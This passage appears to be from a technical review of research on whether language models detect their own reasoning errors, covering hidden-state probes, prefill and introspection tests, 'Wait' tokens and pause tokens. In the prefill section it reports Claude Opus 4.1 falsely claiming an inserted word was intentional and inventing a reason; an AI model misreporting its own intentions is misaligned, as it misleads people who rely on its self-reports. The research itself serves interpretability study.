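Kumaran and colleagues read the hidden state at the line break immediately after the answer, a position they call PANL, for "post-answer newline". The instruction to check the answer comes later in the prompt, so it can't affect the hidden state at PANL. The model therefore computed any evaluation found there before the prompt asked for one.

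The researchers trained probes on this state and compared them with the best combination of other measures, including token probabilities and stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| What is predicted | Other measures | Hidden state at PANL |
|---|---|---|
| The model's yes/no verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The model's yes/no verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
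| Whether a changed answer is right, after a wrong one | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject (0.737), but token probabilities alone did not (0.481). This is the best behavioural evidence for a second-order signal, since the model's judgement of an answer must depend on something other than the probability used to select it.

The high figures for the verdict measure only how well the probe predicts the model's reply. Even a probe that predicted the reply perfectly would miss the 68% of errors that the model confirms. Successful corrections are harder to predict. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had confirmed, but only about a third of the changes produced a right answer. The AUROC for predicting which changes would succeed was 0.614, modestly better than chance. For a smaller model,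 Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 0.774.

Gemma also separated right answers from wrong ones better when the researchers supplied the wrong answers, even plausible ones. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness on Sudoku and multiplication, where models recognised inserted errors more often than realistic ones.

### Removing and restoring the signal

To find out whether the model uses the state at PANL, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on 1,000 of the questions. They measured how well the verdicts separated right from wrong answers:

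d′ = z(share of right answers confirmed) − z(share of wrong answers confirmed)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, and d′ is zero when the model confirms both kinds equally often. In the unaltered model, d′ was 1.17. The researchers then replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages, which removed the information about what the answer was, and d′ fell to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state at PANL alone, in layer 30, raised d′ to 0.89, so this one vector recovered about 74% of the lost ability.

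Restoring the state at PANL changed the outcome, but restoring it one position later had no effect, even though a probe could predict the verdict from either position.

Deleting the state at PANL from an otherwise intact model also had no effect. The last token of the answer appears to hold a second copy. Deleting only that copy reduced d′ to 0.82 in layer 27, and deleting both reduced it to 0.31. Testing only the PANL deletion would have wrongly suggested that PANL plays no part.

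The signal therefore affects the model's verdict. The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B. But the model gave a verdict because a prompt asked for one. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use the same signal to backtrack on their own, but they did not test this. The signal they measured also arises after the answer is complete, so it could trigger a retraction but could not prevent the model from writing the wrong answer.

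### A corrupted context and a wrong final answer

One detector can be much more accurate than another and still be less useful. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with two to four linked steps. The program replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one, for instance by adding 3 and 3 instead of multiplying them, and the model had to continue. The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without its thinking mode.

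Probes distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. A probe trained on four of the five kinds of error still detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, so the probes were not just recognising familiar mistakes. Signals computed from the token probabilities never exceeded an AUROC of 0.70. Outside thinking mode, each model produced 258 responses, none of which expressed doubt.

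The same probes could not predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. Their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, roughly chance. Every context in that comparison contains an error, so the probes give nearly all of them a high score, whether or not the model later recovers.

The title's "gap" therefore comes partly from using a probe trained to detect corruption to predict failure as well. A probe trained to predict failure might do better. Outside thinking mode, the models also solved only 23% to 31% of the problems with a clean context, so the failure figures are based on the few right answers that a planted error could change.

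### Three ways to act on the alarm

Goel and colleagues also let the probe trigger an intervention while the model worked. One version added an instruction to recheck the earlier work. Another had the model rewrite the previous step and continue from there. The last had the model write several candidates for the next step, and a program kept the one whose hidden states the probe scored as least like an error. The table totals the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 problems, all with a planted error, so the "right answers" are ones the model had reached despite it.

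| Intervention | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Rewriting the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Choosing among several continuations | 4 | 1 |

Rewriting helped most when the planted error was a wrong unit, rescuing seven answers and breaking one. It did harm when the error was a percentage taken from the wrong base, rescuing two answers and breaking four. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing among continuations rescued four answers and broke none, but it took roughly ten times the computation.

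These numbers are too small to rank the methods. If rescues and breakages were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 16 would occur about half the time, one at least as uneven as 4 to 1 more than a third of the time, and a 4 to 0 split in either direction one time in eight. Every problem contained an error, so the table also can't show how many sound chains false alarms would break.

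Rewriting reduced the share of corrupted problems on which the probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. Goel and colleagues conclude that the state the probe detects is not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers. Another possible explanation is that the models could not solve most of these problems even without the planted error.

### Finding the step at which reasoning fails

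Rewriting the previous step can help only if the error is in that step. A model that stops to repair its reasoning needs information about how far back to go and whether a repair is possible. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can provide that information for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, running in thinking mode on hard maths problems.

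They cut each chain of thought into steps of at least 400 tokens. At about every second step, they had the model continue from that point several times, usually eight or sixteen, and recorded the share p̂ of continuations that reached the right answer. The best value still reachable from step t is

V*ₜ = max p̂ₛ over all tested steps s ≥ t

The failing step is the first one at which V* is 0.1 or less. If p̂ is 0.75 at the start and then 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0 after steps 1 to 5, V* is 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, and step 4 is the failing step. Step 2 doesn't count, because the reasoning became recoverable again at step 3.

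Some wrong reasoning chains are unrecoverable from the start, which the paper calls a capability gap, and the model should decline to answer. Others are near misses, still recoverable at every tested step, and the model should try again. The rest become unrecoverable partway through, and the model should return to an earlier step.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer is right had an AUROC of 0.81, only slightly above the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier that used eleven features of the written text, such as how often the model backtracks. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe on the larger model missed 47% of the near misses, 80% of the capability gaps and 81% of the chains that failed partway. So it missed more of the failures that further writing would be least likely to fix. This ranking depends on how the probe is trained, because another probe on the same hidden states missed a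 larger share of near misses than of chains that failed partway.

The researchers had less success locating the failing step. They trained a probe for this on complete chains from the smaller model, and it came within two steps 46.3% of the time. A rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through the chain came that close 46.9% of the time, because failures tend to come late, typically about 70% of the way through. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. The two-step margin is also generous, since it covers at least 2,000 tokens.

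The hidden states probably hold a little more information than that result suggests. Averaging several probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training setups. The labels were also noisy. The researchers labelled 815 failures twice, and 84 received a different type the second time. In about half of the chains, the hidden state used for the last step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the probes and readings they tested.

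Repeated continuations can locate the failing step without a probe. One such search came within two steps of it in 80.4% of cases, but this figure isn't comparable with the probe's because the search used the same continuations that had defined the failing step. The search also takes many extra runs of the model.

The failing step is harder for a detector to identify during generation, because it depends partly on text the model hasn't written yet. In the example above, p̂ is zero after both step 2 and step 4, and only the text that follows distinguishes them.

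### Words that the model did not choose

A different kind of conflict arises when someone else writes part of the model's reply. Software often allows a prefill, which is text placed in the model's turn as though the model had written it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefills to test whether a model can compare a prefilled word with what it had been about to write.

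Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, showed several Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He replaced the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

He then added a vector for "bread" to the model's hidden states over the original sentence, before the inserted word, and asked the same question. To obtain the vector, he took the hidden state just before the reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often after this change. In some replies it claimed that "bread" had been intentional and invented a reason for having thought of it.

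Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding a vector for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the matching vector after the inserted word. The model's reply therefore depends on hidden states from before the word appeared, which hold something like a record of what it was going to write. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and it peaked slightly past the middle layer.

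This is good causal evidence that the model compares an earlier hidden state with the text. A model would need a similar comparison to reject a fish in place of a seahorse. But a random word is much more out of place than most mistakes, and the model rejected it only when asked directly.

In a related test, Lindsey added a concept vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of inserted passages that opposed its usual preferences, with no false alarms. They also report that in 32% to 40% of trials, the model either identified a passage without departing from it or departed from it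 without identifying it.

### How models recognise inserted text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that open chat models given an open-ended prompt largely settle on a topic before writing the first token. Prefilling the reply with a different topic makes a model's next predictions less certain. The models could also report that a reply had been prefilled when asked directly, but this relies on a separate mechanism that operates only just before the model gives its answer, so it may not run at all while the model is writing.

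They also found a signal that does operate during ordinary writing. The hidden states represent how surprising the latest token was, given the model's own previous prediction:

surprise = −log p(the latest token)

Altering this representation changed how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. An unexpected token makes the model less certain about what follows. Partly for this reason, chat models are much more certain in their predictions when they wrote the preceding text than when another model did.

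Surprise, like any first-order measure, is limited as a stop signal. If the software always picks the top-scoring token, a model's own mistake is the least surprising token it could have written. The signal would respond to an inserted word or an unlikely token picked by random sampling, but hardly at all to a confident error. Its measured effect is to make the next prediction less certain, but the model keeps writing.

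Work on injected concepts suggests one reason why a detected anomaly may not reach the text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B answers when asked about injected thoughts. Features in the later layers, which the paper calls gates, promote the answer "No" by default. An injected concept weakly activates many other features, which together suppress the gates. When the researchers set the gates back to their normal level, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

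The model can detect more than it reports when it answers "No" by default. After the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests from the hidden states, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms on new concepts.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also discusses an objection by Godet, who found that injecting a concept into another model, Mistral-22B, made it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, including whether 1 + 1 = 3. Some apparent detections could therefore result from a general push toward "Yes". But Godet still found above-chance detection in a test without yes/no answers. These experiments change the hidden states artificially, so it is an open question whether a similar default suppresses signals about ordinary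 mistakes.

### Why a model may not use a signal that a probe can read

Measured against the four conditions for a stop-signal, the main studies support different parts of the case.

| Study | Detection | Causal effect | Halting action | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Yes, for the model's own errors | Yes, on the verdict | Rejects the answer when asked | Rejects 32% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones |
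| Goel and colleagues | Yes, for planted errors | Not shown | Only through an outside program | Near perfect for planted errors, chance for final failure |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Partly | Not tested | None | Misses 47% to 81% of wrong chains in the larger model, depending on the type |
| Lindsey | Yes, for inserted words | Yes, on the reply | Disowns the word when asked | Not measured on ordinary mistakes |

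A model can detect an error without the detection affecting its output. Suppose the last hidden state is (1, 1, e), where e is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A probe that reads the third number is always right about whether an error occurred. If the output matrix has the row (2, 1, 0) for the next word of the sentence and (1, 0, 0) for the end token, their scores are 3 and 1 whatever the value of e, so the model continues. If the end token's row were (1, 0, 3) instead, its score after an error would be 4, and the model would stop.

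In a real model, later layers could also pick up the third number and pass it on, but only a causal intervention can show whether they do. G. and Lindsey intervened on two quantities they could decode from the hidden states. Changing the representation of surprise affected the model's certainty, while changing a representation of the certainty itself had only a marginal effect, even though both were equally easy to decode.

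The probe also has an advantage over the model because a researcher trains it on labelled errors, solely to detect them. Ordinary training may lead a model to represent errors because that helps it predict text such as a teacher's corrections or a reply that points out a mistake. But training is much less likely to connect that representation to the end token if few of the training texts stop after an error.

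## Whether writing "Wait" changes what follows

A written word joins the prefix, and every later token depends on it, whereas an error signal in the hidden states may have no effect on the output. Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before they reconsider a step. Researchers have added these hesitation markers where a model would not have written them, banned them where it would, and examined the hidden states just before them.

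### The same error from the user and from the model

Ken Tsui built *Self-Correction Bench* to test whether a model leaves an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. Each test puts the same error either in the user's message or, as a prefill, in the model's own reply. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." The model replied that the sum is 2 when the error came from the user, but ended its reply without a correction when the error was prefilled.

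Tsui's measure of the difference is

blind spot = 1 − A_model / A_user

Here A_model is the share of correct final answers when the error is in the model's reply, and A_user is the share when the error is in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%.

The errors come in three sets:

- 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, for example about which of two numbers is larger.
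- 1,313 school problems from GSM8K, with solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake.
- 448 harder maths problems, with solutions in which a language model had made a real mistake.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that had no reasoning training or had their thinking mode switched off. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-32B recovered from 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, an older commercial model, recovered from 99.7% of the trivial errors when they came from the user, but from 42.7% when they were in its own reply.

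Tsui also looked for the difference inside two of the models. Tsui compared the hidden state at the last token of the error when the error was in the model's reply and when it was in the user's message, then averaged the difference over many examples. This gave a direction that separates the model's errors from the user's. Subtracting it while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own reply raised accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random direction of the same length left accuracy at 1.9%. The model reached 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so this direction accounts for only part of the gap.

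The models had not made these errors themselves. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to those models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest. The 64.5% therefore measures how strongly correction depends on who seems to have made the error, not how often models overlook mistakes they could fix.

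### Adding one word

Tsui then appended "Wait" to the erroneous reply and let the model continue. The average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Where the error is | Trivial questions | School problems | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Model's reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
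| Model's reply, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

The effect is large on every set, but the 89.3% is a relative change in a ratio, which makes the effect sound more complete than it is. When "Wait" followed a real mistake, the models still got half of the problems wrong.

Every test contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. This matters most for the trivial questions, because half of them offer only two options, and a model that switched its answer whenever it read "Wait" would get all of those right.

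Reasoning models did well without an added "Wait". DeepSeek-V3 averaged 56.7% over the three sets and 90.2% with "Wait" added, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, averaged 90.8% without the addition. Some reasoning models write the word on their own, as QwQ-32B did at the start of its continuation after 77% of the real mistakes.

### Why one word can be enough

The probability of a correction is the sum of two routes, one that begins with "Wait" and one that doesn't:

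p(correction) = p(Wait) · p(correction | Wait) + p(other) · p(correction | other)

Suppose a model that has just given a wrong answer has a 1% probability of writing "Wait" next. Suppose also that it corrects the answer 80% of the time after "Wait" and 0.5% of the time otherwise. The total probability of a correction is then about 1.3%. Appending "Wait" to the answer raises that probability to 80%. This doesn't change the model, and the word contains no information about what is wrong or where, so the model still has to find the error from the rest of the prefix.

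Adding "Wait" after "The answer is 3." also keeps the model from stopping where a reply would naturally end. Some of the gain may come just from writing more, or from the extra computation that another token brings, which researchers have studied separately with silent pause tokens. Comparing "Wait" with "But" or "However" doesn't separate these effects from the effect of the word's meaning, because those words also introduce a contrast. A neutral word such as "So" would be a better control.

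Tsui traces the low probability of "Wait" to the text used for finetuning. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained no correction markers. In two collections of reasoning traces (chains of thought written by reasoning models), the median examples contained 30 and 170, though such traces are also much longer. On this account, models learn from pretraining what tends to follow "Wait" and learn from finetuning not to write it in a reply.

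The hidden states fit this explanation but don't confirm it. Appending "Wait" moved them by at most 0.09 units on average along the direction that separates the two kinds of error, compared with 3 units in the steering experiment above. So the word seems to work mainly in some other way, which Tsui leaves for future work.

Finetuning Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning traces gives more direct evidence. It cut the model's blind spot by 76%. On school maths problems, accuracy after an error in the model's own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, even though more than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with maths. The blind spot on these problems also looked smaller because accuracy after the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Without that fall, the remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%.

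### A proposed spectral theory

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They describe how a small change in one hidden state affects the next with a matrix Jₜ, and multiply these matrices over T steps:

F = J₁ J₂ … J_T

The spectral radius ρ of F is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If F is applied repeatedly, a disturbance shrinks when ρ is below 1 and can persist or grow when ρ is 1 or more. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1. They also claim that a marker triggers correction only if its relative effect on the hidden state, κ, exceeds

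κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The theory assumes that each Jₜ has a bounded size, that F has a single leading eigenvalue, and that each hidden state equals the previous one plus a smooth change. Another assumption about the size of training updates applies only to a separate result on reinforcement learning.

The proof's assumption about successive states is doubtful because, in a transformer, such additions link the layers at one token position, while attention carries information between positions. The proof also treats a user's error as fixed text and a model's error as a disturbance that spreads through the hidden states, whereas both are fixed text in Tsui's tests.

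Petrova and Vejsiu give κ for "Wait" as about 0.243, well above the threshold of 0.026 at ρ = 0.95. But their theory predicts no blind spot at ρ = 0.95, and they call the threshold vacuous at ρ ≥ 1, where the theory does predict one.

The paper does report ρ above 1 in text models with blind spots of 61% to 70%, and below 1 in models with blind spots of 8% to 14%. If other researchers can reproduce that pattern, ρ could be a useful diagnostic even without the proof.

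### Banning the words

If "Wait" were necessary for checking, a reasoning model that couldn't write it should make more mistakes. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, using a method they call NoWait. They collected the 17 words that most often marked reflection in QwQ-32B's reasoning, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe", "check" and "verify". At every step, the software gives a large negative score to any token that contains one of these words, so the model almost never writes it. The researchers removed false matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

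The table compares NoWait with a prompt meant to skip the thinking altogether, on two school maths contests.

| Model and test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words banned | Accuracy, thinking skipped | Tokens, normal | Tokens, words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | 72.5% | 7,542 | 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 40.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 80.8% | 6,366 | 4,524 |
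| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | 31.3% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B, AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 59.5% | 6,424 | 5,560 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

On the maths tests, the ban shortened the reasoning by 13% to 31% and had no consistent effect on accuracy. Many of the differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a difference of two percentage points over five runs is only three of 150 attempts. Some of the gains may also come from the length limit, because a response that reached 32,768 tokens before it finished its reasoning counted as wrong. The reasoning itself matters, since all three models did much worse when the prompt told them to skip it.

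The models still checked their work, using other words. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B with the words banned discarded a root that didn't fit, then substituted its solution into both original equations. Without the ban, it repeatedly wrote that it would check again and derived essentially the same algebra five times. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ban removes unnecessary reflection and keeps useful reflection. Their evidence is a handful of examples, so it shows that checking can continue without the banned words but not how often it does.

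Banning the words sometimes lowered scores. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, lost 7.3 percentage points on one test while its reasoning became 60% shorter. Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to distillation, since Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning instead. But the distilled models were also smaller, so size could be part of the reason.

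A second experiment can be reconciled with the first, although the two seem to conflict. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) banned the words most associated with wrong answers. Average accuracy across three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. However, each model had its own list of banned words. QwQ's consisted of "This", "If", "In", "The" and "Alternatively", so its loss is not evidence about "Wait". The DeepSeek model's list included both "Wait" and "But". That model is distilled but, at 32 billion parameters, no smaller than QwQ, and its loss fits the idea that distilled models depend more on these words.

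### Hidden states just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for the internal states that make the word more or less likely. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B together with the base model behind it. Their tool, a crosscoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder but extracts features from two models at once. It found 32,768 features in one middle layer. For each feature j, they estimated

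mⱼ = M − M(feature j set to zero)

where M is the total probability of "wait" in all its spellings as the next token. A positive value means that the feature promotes the word, and a negative value means that it suppresses it. The researchers kept the 50 features at each end of the ranking.

They then added each feature to the hidden states at ten different strengths while the model worked on one problem, which was to find three primes that add up to 100. Strengthening the promoting features often produced only "wait wait wait", although one of them made the model bring up unrelated news. The suppressing features had more varied effects. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its original approach, repeated that it didn't know or wrapped up its answer. Reversing a feature that led to a conclusion made the model look for another possibility.

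The state before "wait" therefore contains information that can change the kind of reasoning that follows. However, the interventions were very strong. At a strength of 1.5, the added vector was one and a half times as long as the hidden state. Random vectors of that length might also disrupt the model, so they would be a useful comparison.

A larger test strengthened four of the features for the first 100 tokens of the response. It used 100 competition problems, of which the unaltered model had solved 81. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 84% with the three features that suppress "wait", but fell to 61% with the one that promotes it. All four made the responses longer, by 21% to 45%.

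These features may not detect errors. Troitskii and colleagues selected them for their effect on how likely the model is to write "wait", and did not compare their activity after errors with their activity after sound steps. A feature could make "wait" more likely because the model has detected a contradiction, because the problem is difficult, or because the word often appears at such points in training text.

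### "Wait" before and after the answer becomes probable

Hwang and colleagues examined where the word occurs in relation to the answer. They cut a chain of thought off at many points and prompted the model for its answer each time. For an answer such as 204, they computed

P(204) = P(2) · P(0 | 2) · P(4 | 20)

In reasoning that ended with the right answer, this probability usually jumped at some point rather than rising smoothly. The researchers placed the jump where the average of the next four points most exceeded the average of the previous four. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A typical recall is "Wait, but let me double-check", written when the model would already have given the right answer if asked.

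A "wait" after the jump may still introduce a sensible check, just as a person may recheck a correct sum. But it can't mark an error in an answer that is right, so the word alone is poor evidence that the model has detected an error.

Hwang and colleagues compared rethinks in the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000. The s1.1-32B model wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but the distilled model's were about four times as likely to be followed, within 384 tokens, by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the answer's probability. From its small training set, s1.1-32B seems to have learned to write rethinks better than it learned when to use them.

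This doesn't show that the word caused the jumps. If the right answer starts out improbable and ends up probable, its probability must rise somewhere in the chain of thought, and "wait" is common enough to appear nearby by chance. Hwang and colleagues say their findings are correlational and that testing the word's role would require intervening on individual "wait" tokens.

The distilled model was somewhat more likely to write "Wait" in chains that ended in a wrong answer. At the start of a paragraph, it gave the word an average probability of 25.8% in those chains and 15.4% in chains that ended in a right answer. If all chains had the same number of paragraphs, seeing a paragraph open with "Wait" would raise the estimated chance of a wrong answer from 19%, the share of problems the model got wrong, to about 28%. Part of that increase may only reflect how hard the problem is.

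### Where the word comes from

Reports on DeepSeek-R1 described an "aha moment" during reinforcement learning, when the model began to write "wait" and reconsider its steps. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) checked whether reinforcement learning produces the word by counting it at 120 points in the training of open models, mostly on a set of 500 competition problems.

Eighteen of the models had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, starting from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one began to write the word more than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, the study's threshold for near-absence. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other openings such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not take its place.

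By contrast, finetuning on reasoning traces usually introduced the word. Of 14 models whose base models did not use "Wait", 13 began using it, at a median rate of 3.5 per 1,000 tokens. The exception opened many sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. In the OLMo-3 family, described in the *Olmo 3* report, the rate was 0.04 after the first stage of pretraining and 4.03 after midtraining, which included reasoning traces. These comparisons show at which training stage models began using the word, but not which documents they learned it from.

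Reinforcement learning can make a model that already writes "Wait" write it more often. When OLMo-3's developers applied it directly to their base model, the rate of "Wait" rose from about 5 to about 13 per 1,000 tokens, and accuracy rose from 52% to 85%. The model also used the word differently. Before this training, it wrote sentences such as "Wait, is that correct?" Afterwards, one solution contained the word 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a value that was already right.

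The increase was also largest on the easiest problems. On the school math problems in GSM8K, the rate rose from 4.6 to 17.1 per 1,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, a much harder contest, it rose only from 5.0 to 7.4. If the word mainly marked errors the model had found, the increase would more likely be largest on the harder problems.

A word that a model picks up by imitation can still come at the right moment. Kou and colleagues therefore test it as an alarm. They give a model a series of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error, and record whether "wait" or a similar word appears in the next two sentences. They compare HR, the share of wrong copies followed by a marker, with FA, the share of correct ones, using d′, the measure of separation that Kumaran and colleagues applied to yes/no verdicts. A second measure is

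c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FA)]

Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3's reinforcement learning made the markers more sensitive to errors but also lowered c. A lower c means that the markers appear more readily whether or not there is an error.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training raises HR from 20% to 60% and FA from 10% to 35%. Then d′ rises from 0.44 to 0.64 and c falls from 1.06 to 0.07. If one step in 20 contains an error, 1,000 steps would produce 10 correct alarms and 95 false ones before the training, and 30 correct and about 330 false ones after it. The alarm would catch three times as many errors, but the share of alarms that are correct would fall from about 10% to 8%. A marker can therefore become a better detector overall while each occurrence becomes weaker evidence of an error.

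### When a written error carries into the answer

The planted errors in *Self-Correction Bench* also show when the written reasoning determines the answer. Models without reasoning training usually carried through an error planted in their own solution to a school problem, and only 18.3% of their final answers were right. Models finetuned on reasoning traces often recovered. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer after 91.6% of the same errors, slightly more often than when the errors came from the user.

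A model can reach the right answer after a planted error in two ways. It may retract the error and continue from the corrected step, in which case the new text probably affects the answer. Or it may calculate the right result without mentioning the error, in which case the written steps don't lead to the answer they appear to support. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Using another language model to sort them is risky, because Kou and colleagues found that automated judges can reverse the trends that human readers see in revisions.

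The jumps that Hwang and colleagues measured suggest that reasoning written before the right answer becomes probable can affect the outcome, while much of the checking after that point doesn't change the answer.

### Why adding the word helps and banning it costs little

Adding "Wait" and banning it have such different effects partly because the experiments used different models. A model without reasoning training rarely starts to re-examine its own reply, but an added "Wait" can lead it to do so. A reasoning model has many ways to begin a check, and banning "Wait" makes the others more likely.

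Suppose a reasoning model has a 20% chance of starting each paragraph with "Wait" and a 10% chance of starting it with "Substituting", and both words begin a check. Over ten paragraphs, it makes three checks on average and has a 97% chance of making at least one. Banning "Wait" raises the probability of "Substituting" to 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. The average falls to 1.25 checks, but the chance of at least one is still 74%. If one check is usually enough to find an error, the ban makes the text much shorter and reduces accuracy by a smaller proportion.

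"Wait" would also be a poor trigger for halting. OLMo-3's base model writes it about once every 200 tokens. Even if nine in ten occurrences marked a real error, a false alarm would occur about every 2,000 tokens. To wrongly halt only 5% of sound 1,000-token answers, false alarms would have to be roughly ten times rarer, about one every 20,000 tokens.

In practice, "Wait" has mostly served to prolong reasoning, not stop it. The s1.1-32B developers insert it to make the model think for longer. When reasoning models fall into loops, "But" and "Wait" become more frequent just before the repetition begins.

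## Giving a model more computation before the next word

Researchers can give a model extra computation without inserting a word such as "Wait". They can add meaningless tokens or run the same layers several times before each word. Some of these models include a unit that reads a hidden state and ends the extra computation. A stop-signal would need a similar link between a hidden state and an action, although these units end the computation, not the text.

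### Pause tokens

A model normally predicts the first token of its answer as soon as it has processed the prompt. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, added a pause token to the vocabulary, with an input vector that the model learns in training. Answering a question then takes four steps:

1. The software appends 10 or 50 pause tokens to the prompt.
2. The model processes them along with the prompt. With a 100-token prompt and 10 pauses, each layer computes 110 hidden states instead of 100.
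3. The software ignores the model's predictions at every pause except the last.
4. The prediction at the last pause gives the first token of the answer, and generation continues as usual.

The pauses carry no information about the question. The model can process them all at once, so they add little delay but don't let it perform more steps in sequence. A chain of thought allows more sequential steps because the model passes each token it writes back through all its layers. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) therefore describes pauses as more efficient than a chain of thought but strictly less powerful.

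Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. For some models, they inserted pauses equal to 10% of the sequence length at random positions during pretraining. They left the pauses out of the loss, so the model learned to use them but not to write them. They then finetuned the models on nine tasks, with or without pauses. The table gives the larger model's scores in percent.

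| Task | No pauses | Pauses in finetuning only | Pauses in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions (recalling facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
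| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

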